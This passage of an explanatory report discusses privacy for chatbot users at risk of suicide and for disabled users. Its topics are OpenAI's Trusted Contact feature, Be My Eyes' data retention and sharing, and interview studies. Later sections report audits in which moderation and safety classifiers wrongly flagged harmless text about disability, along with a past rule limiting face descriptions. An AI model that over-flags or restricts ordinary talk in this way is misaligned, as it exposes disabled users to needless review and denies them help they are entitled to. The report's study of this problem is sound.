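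### Help that leaves no lasting record

A chatbot can respond to a message about suicide from an adult, as from a teenager, without telling anyone. It can offer a helpline or suggest how to start a conversation with a friend, and the company does not have to keep a flag on the chat or show it to its staff.

The quality of the reply then matters a great deal. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. By an automated grader's ratings, an October 2025 version behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so ordinary ones should go better. But a good reply cannot help someone who ignores it or has already taken an overdose and stopped typing.

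Since May 2026 adults have been able to name someone for OpenAI to alert. The feature, which the company described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), works as follows:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and encourages the user to get in touch first.
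3. Trained staff review the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that suicide came up, with advice on how to help but no part of the conversation.

Because the user chooses the recipient in advance, this is much closer to the norms of confiding in a friend than a report to the police would be. ChatGPT also warns the user before anyone reads the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the company will not send the conversation for this review if no warning appears. This partly provides the notice Christakis recommends, although a frightened user might respond by insisting she was joking.

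The trusted contact feature still requires scanning and human review, but it gives little reason to store conversations for long. If staff normally decide within an hour, OpenAI could delete their copy of the conversation after a few days, which would leave time to correct a mistake. OpenAI gives no such deadline on its pages about the feature.

The people who most need a trusted contact may be the least able to name one. Someone who is isolated may have nobody to ask, and a controlling partner may insist on being chosen. If a user has a friend but does not want OpenAI's staff to read her chat, ChatGPT could draft a message for her to send from her own phone. No reviewer would need to see the conversation, but she would have to send the message herself, when that might be very hard to do.

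## Disabled users and the disclosures that assistance requires

A blind woman who has taken sleeping tablets might have to send a chatbot a photograph of the box to find out what she took. The photograph could show her name, her doctor's name and the drug. A sighted person can describe the problem and leave such details out. Many disabled people have to disclose something private to get any help, and some cannot check what else they have disclosed.

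### What Be My Eyes keeps and shares

Be My Eyes is an app with a million blind and low-vision users, according to the company's *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026). Users can video-call a sighted volunteer or send a photo to Be My AI, which uses an OpenAI model to describe it. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 1 September, the company keeps calls much longer than photos.

| | Photo sent to Be My AI | Video call to a volunteer |
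|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Be My Eyes and OpenAI | The volunteer and Be My Eyes, which records the call |
| Retention period | 60 days | No limit |
| If the user asks for deletion | Be My Eyes deletes it within 30 days | The same, but copies already shared remain |
| AI training | None | Companies such as Microsoft and Meta, unless the user opts out |

Be My Eyes says its AI provider does not store the photos and uses them only to answer the user. The Be My Eyes help page, *Using Be My AI*, gives a retention period of 30 days instead of 60, perhaps because it describes the archive that users see. Be My Eyes may keep any record for longer to settle disputes, ensure safety or enforce its terms. It may also analyse photos to improve the service, but the policy does not specify which staff may look at them.

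Users must let Be My Eyes record their calls to use the app. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), they also grant the company a perpetual licence to the recordings and waive their privacy rights in them. They can, however, opt out of AI training by email and keep the full service.

Be My Eyes has given videos to Microsoft and announced in February that it would also supply Meta (Be My Eyes, 2026). Recipients must keep the videos confidential and destroy them after use. Be My Eyes removes identifying file data and tries to leave out sensitive videos, but warns that it may miss most of the personal information people say or show.

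Blind people could benefit from this sharing. *AccessShare* (2024) notes that companies train large models on sighted people's photos, and that the models do worse on photos blind people take. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) adds that a shortage of such data can strengthen stereotypes.

In its privacy policy, Be My Eyes also treats sensitive information that a user deliberately shows in a call as "manifestly made public" under the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers of personal data to American companies. The GDPR has a similar exception to its ban on processing health data. But a user who shows a prescription to one volunteer has not published it, just as a patient who talks to a doctor has not published what he says. Under contextual integrity, the volunteer is the only recipient the user chose, and a European regulator might well agree that the information was not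 made public.

### Photographs that have to show something private

The clearest count of private content in blind people's photos comes from VizWiz, an older app in which users photographed something and a person elsewhere answered their question. *VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) found private content, including faces, letters, computer screens and pregnancy tests, in about 12% of 44,799 pictures.

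The researchers also had the user's question for 1,403 of the private pictures. In 62% of these, the user was asking about the private content itself, such as the number on a new credit card. In the rest, the user was asking about something else and may not have known the private detail was there.

Software that hides private content would protect someone whose bank statement was accidentally in the picture. As Gurari and colleagues pointed out, it would also stop the app from helping someone who wanted to know what the statement said. Such software was also unreliable, and five years later the models tested for *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024) still struggled to find small private objects without text, or to recognise that a picture contained nothing private.

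AI has since replaced some of the human helpers. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans. One woman used AI to understand her mammogram report instead of asking her sister to show it to her brother-in-law. Another participant used it to sort mail, knowing that a letter might contain something very private that he could not anticipate. A third would not let AI process a photo taken at an expensive restaurant, because he feared losing his disability benefits.

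Be My Eyes tells users not to show identity documents, bank cards, medicines or mail with their address. Its help page suggests asking a trusted friend or relative about sensitive matters instead. This advice is partly sound, because a model can misread a dose. AI told one of Sharma and colleagues' participants several times that a pregnancy test was positive before telling them it was negative.

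Advice to ask a person instead of an AI doesn't help people who turned to AI to keep something private from their families. Asking a volunteer also carries a risk, because some have posted videos of their calls online, often filmed with a separate device that the app cannot detect. Be My Eyes puts the number at fewer than 30 in 1.5 million calls.

Whether an image is stored seems to matter more to many blind people than whether a machine or a person reads it. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled AI users in the United States. Among blind and low-vision users of image-description tools, 60% would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, according to the foundation's *Privacy Concerns*. Only 16% would prefer AI if the tool shared the images with a technology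 company. Be My AI falls between these two cases because only Be My Eyes stores the photo.

### Disclosing a need without naming a diagnosis

People have more control over what they disclose in text than in a photograph. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled American adults about what they tell chatbots. Many disclosed a need but not the diagnosis behind it. To find accessible outings, one had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never named the condition.

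Advising users to describe the help they need instead of naming their condition is more useful than telling them not to share sensitive details, but it does not help when they have questions about an illness itself. A chatbot may also infer information that a user has not disclosed. One participant believed that ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from the documents they uploaded.

Six of the twelve participants found it easier to tell a chatbot about their disability than to tell people, mainly because it would not judge them. Three others, who thought more about the company behind the chatbot, disclosed less. One of these three acknowledged that they could be this cautious because they had a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service that many blind people lack.

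Seven participants welcomed chatbots' memory features because they were tired of repeatedly explaining their disability, or because typing was slow. But memory also carried details into conversations where they didn't belong. After one participant mentioned having caregivers, the chatbot added a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap every time it suggested drinking water.

People who use chatbots for help with communication may have to disclose even more. Taheri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autistic workers relied on a language model for this help, and one called it "the only thing I can trust". A worker who wants to know whether a manager's email is angry has to paste in the email, including any details about colleagues.

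Taheri and colleagues also cite research in which language models both helped and hindered people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), such as a device that speaks typed words. If an online model expands a user's few typed words into full sentences, its provider may receive what she says to her doctor and her partner. A speaking person would be in a similar position if a company recorded her conversations all day.

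The interviews included few or no people with intellectual disabilities. The participants' strategies may not work for everyone, because it takes considerable skill to decide which details a task requires and leave out the rest.

### Whether classifiers flag disabled users more often

"I can't get out of bed and nobody has come" might be an ordinary complaint from someone whose carer is late and a sign of crisis from someone else. If classifiers often confuse the two, companies will keep more of disabled people's chats for longer, and reviewers will read more of them.

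Researchers first noticed a related problem in software that detects hate speech and insults. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites studies from 2022 to 2024 in which models labelled neutral or positive talk about disability as toxic. A model can learn this mistake if "disabled" appears mostly in abusive training examples. Unusual phrasing can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers found that hate speech data linked features of African American English with hate.

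Newer tests have had mixed results. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries in 2024. On one dataset, Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of harmless text about Jewish and disabled people, the groups it handled worst. OpenAI's service did much better, and on the same dataset it distinguished hateful from harmless text more accurately when the text was about disabled people than when it was about any other group. Most of the services also missed a lot of hate speech against disabled people.

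The researchers also swapped group names within otherwise identical sentences, which is a fairer test of whether a word alone causes a flag. But they had too few sentences about disability to draw a conclusion. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared comments about physical, intellectual and psychiatric disabilities with one another, so its results cannot show whether mentioning a disability at all makes a flag more likely.

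*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) warns that the safety classifiers common in chat applications often react too strongly to content about marginalised groups. But the two audits mainly tested public comments about disabled people, not private messages written by them. None of these studies measured how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini flags disabled users' chats for self-harm or violence. The older findings are a good reason to suspect that current chatbots are biased, but they don't show how large any bias is.

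Even an unbiased classifier would more often flag people who depend on a chatbot. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chats, and that these errors are independent. Someone with 100 chats a year has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag, while someone with 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the classifier were three times as likely to misread the heavier user's language, that user's chance would rise to 95%.

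### Consent with support, and carers who share an account

Some people with intellectual disabilities need help to understand what they are agreeing to when they use a chatbot. In supported decision-making, someone they trust explains the choices but leaves the decision to them, whereas a guardian decides for them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires the countries that have joined it to provide access to this support.

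A supporter could easily explain that Be My Eyes records a call and may give the video to Meta, but a perpetual licence and a waiver of privacy rights would be much harder to explain. Companies could ask about each use separately, in plain language, and ask again after the person has used the app for a while. The American Foundation for the Blind's survey shows that disabled people can be asked about AI and privacy in a form they can use. The foundation offered the survey in plain language and let people answer by phone or in American Sign Language.

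A supporter can help with a user's settings without reading her conversations, but anyone who signs in to an account can usually see both. Be My Eyes forbids users to share their login details, so a user who needs a carer to sign in for her would probably break the terms. The rule protects people from dishonest helpers, but it makes no allowance for those who cannot manage an account alone. A separate login for supporters, with access to the settings but not the conversations, would serve these users better.

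Some users may most want to keep their chats from someone they know. Suppose a woman suspects her carer of stealing and asks a chatbot what to do. If the carer knows her password, the saved chat could put her in danger, and deleting it would help even if the company kept its own copy for another 30 days. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account, was happy for the chatbot to remember everything as long as nobody else could open the account.

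Shared accounts can also lead a chatbot to confuse one user with another. A participant who did research for clients found that the chatbot had attributed a client's details to the participant. If a carer used a disabled person's account to ask about his own suicidal thoughts, a flag could likewise count against the disabled person. Taheri and colleagues suggest that chatbots distinguish between people who share an account.

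### What disabled people's organisations ask for

Disabled people's organisations want AI companies to learn more from disabled people. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, praised Be My Eyes' data-sharing principles, which give the blind members of its board the final say over AI training. He said it was critical for other companies to take similar steps (Be My Eyes, 2024). In a 2025 study, the American Foundation for the Blind called for audits of datasets and models for bias against disabled people, according to a summary in the Pacific ADA Center's *Impact of artificial intelligence for people with disabilities* (2025).

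Many disabled people also want companies to keep less of what they disclose. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' study asked for their data to be processed on their own devices and for guarantees that companies would store nothing. Companies could meet both demands by learning from people who volunteer their data and quickly deleting everyone else's. Five participants in Taheri and colleagues' study were more willing to have their information reused if it was not tied to their identity and served a collective purpose, such as research.

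OpenAI's safety rules used to restrict how its model described faces in photos. Some 19,000 blind people tested the model through Be My Eyes, whose vice chair, Bryan Bashin, says their feedback persuaded OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions. A similar group of disabled users could test whether self-harm classifiers wrongly flag ordinary talk about care as a crisis. They could write pairs of messages that differ only in whether they mention a disability, so the company would not have to search anyone's private chats to find out who is disabled.
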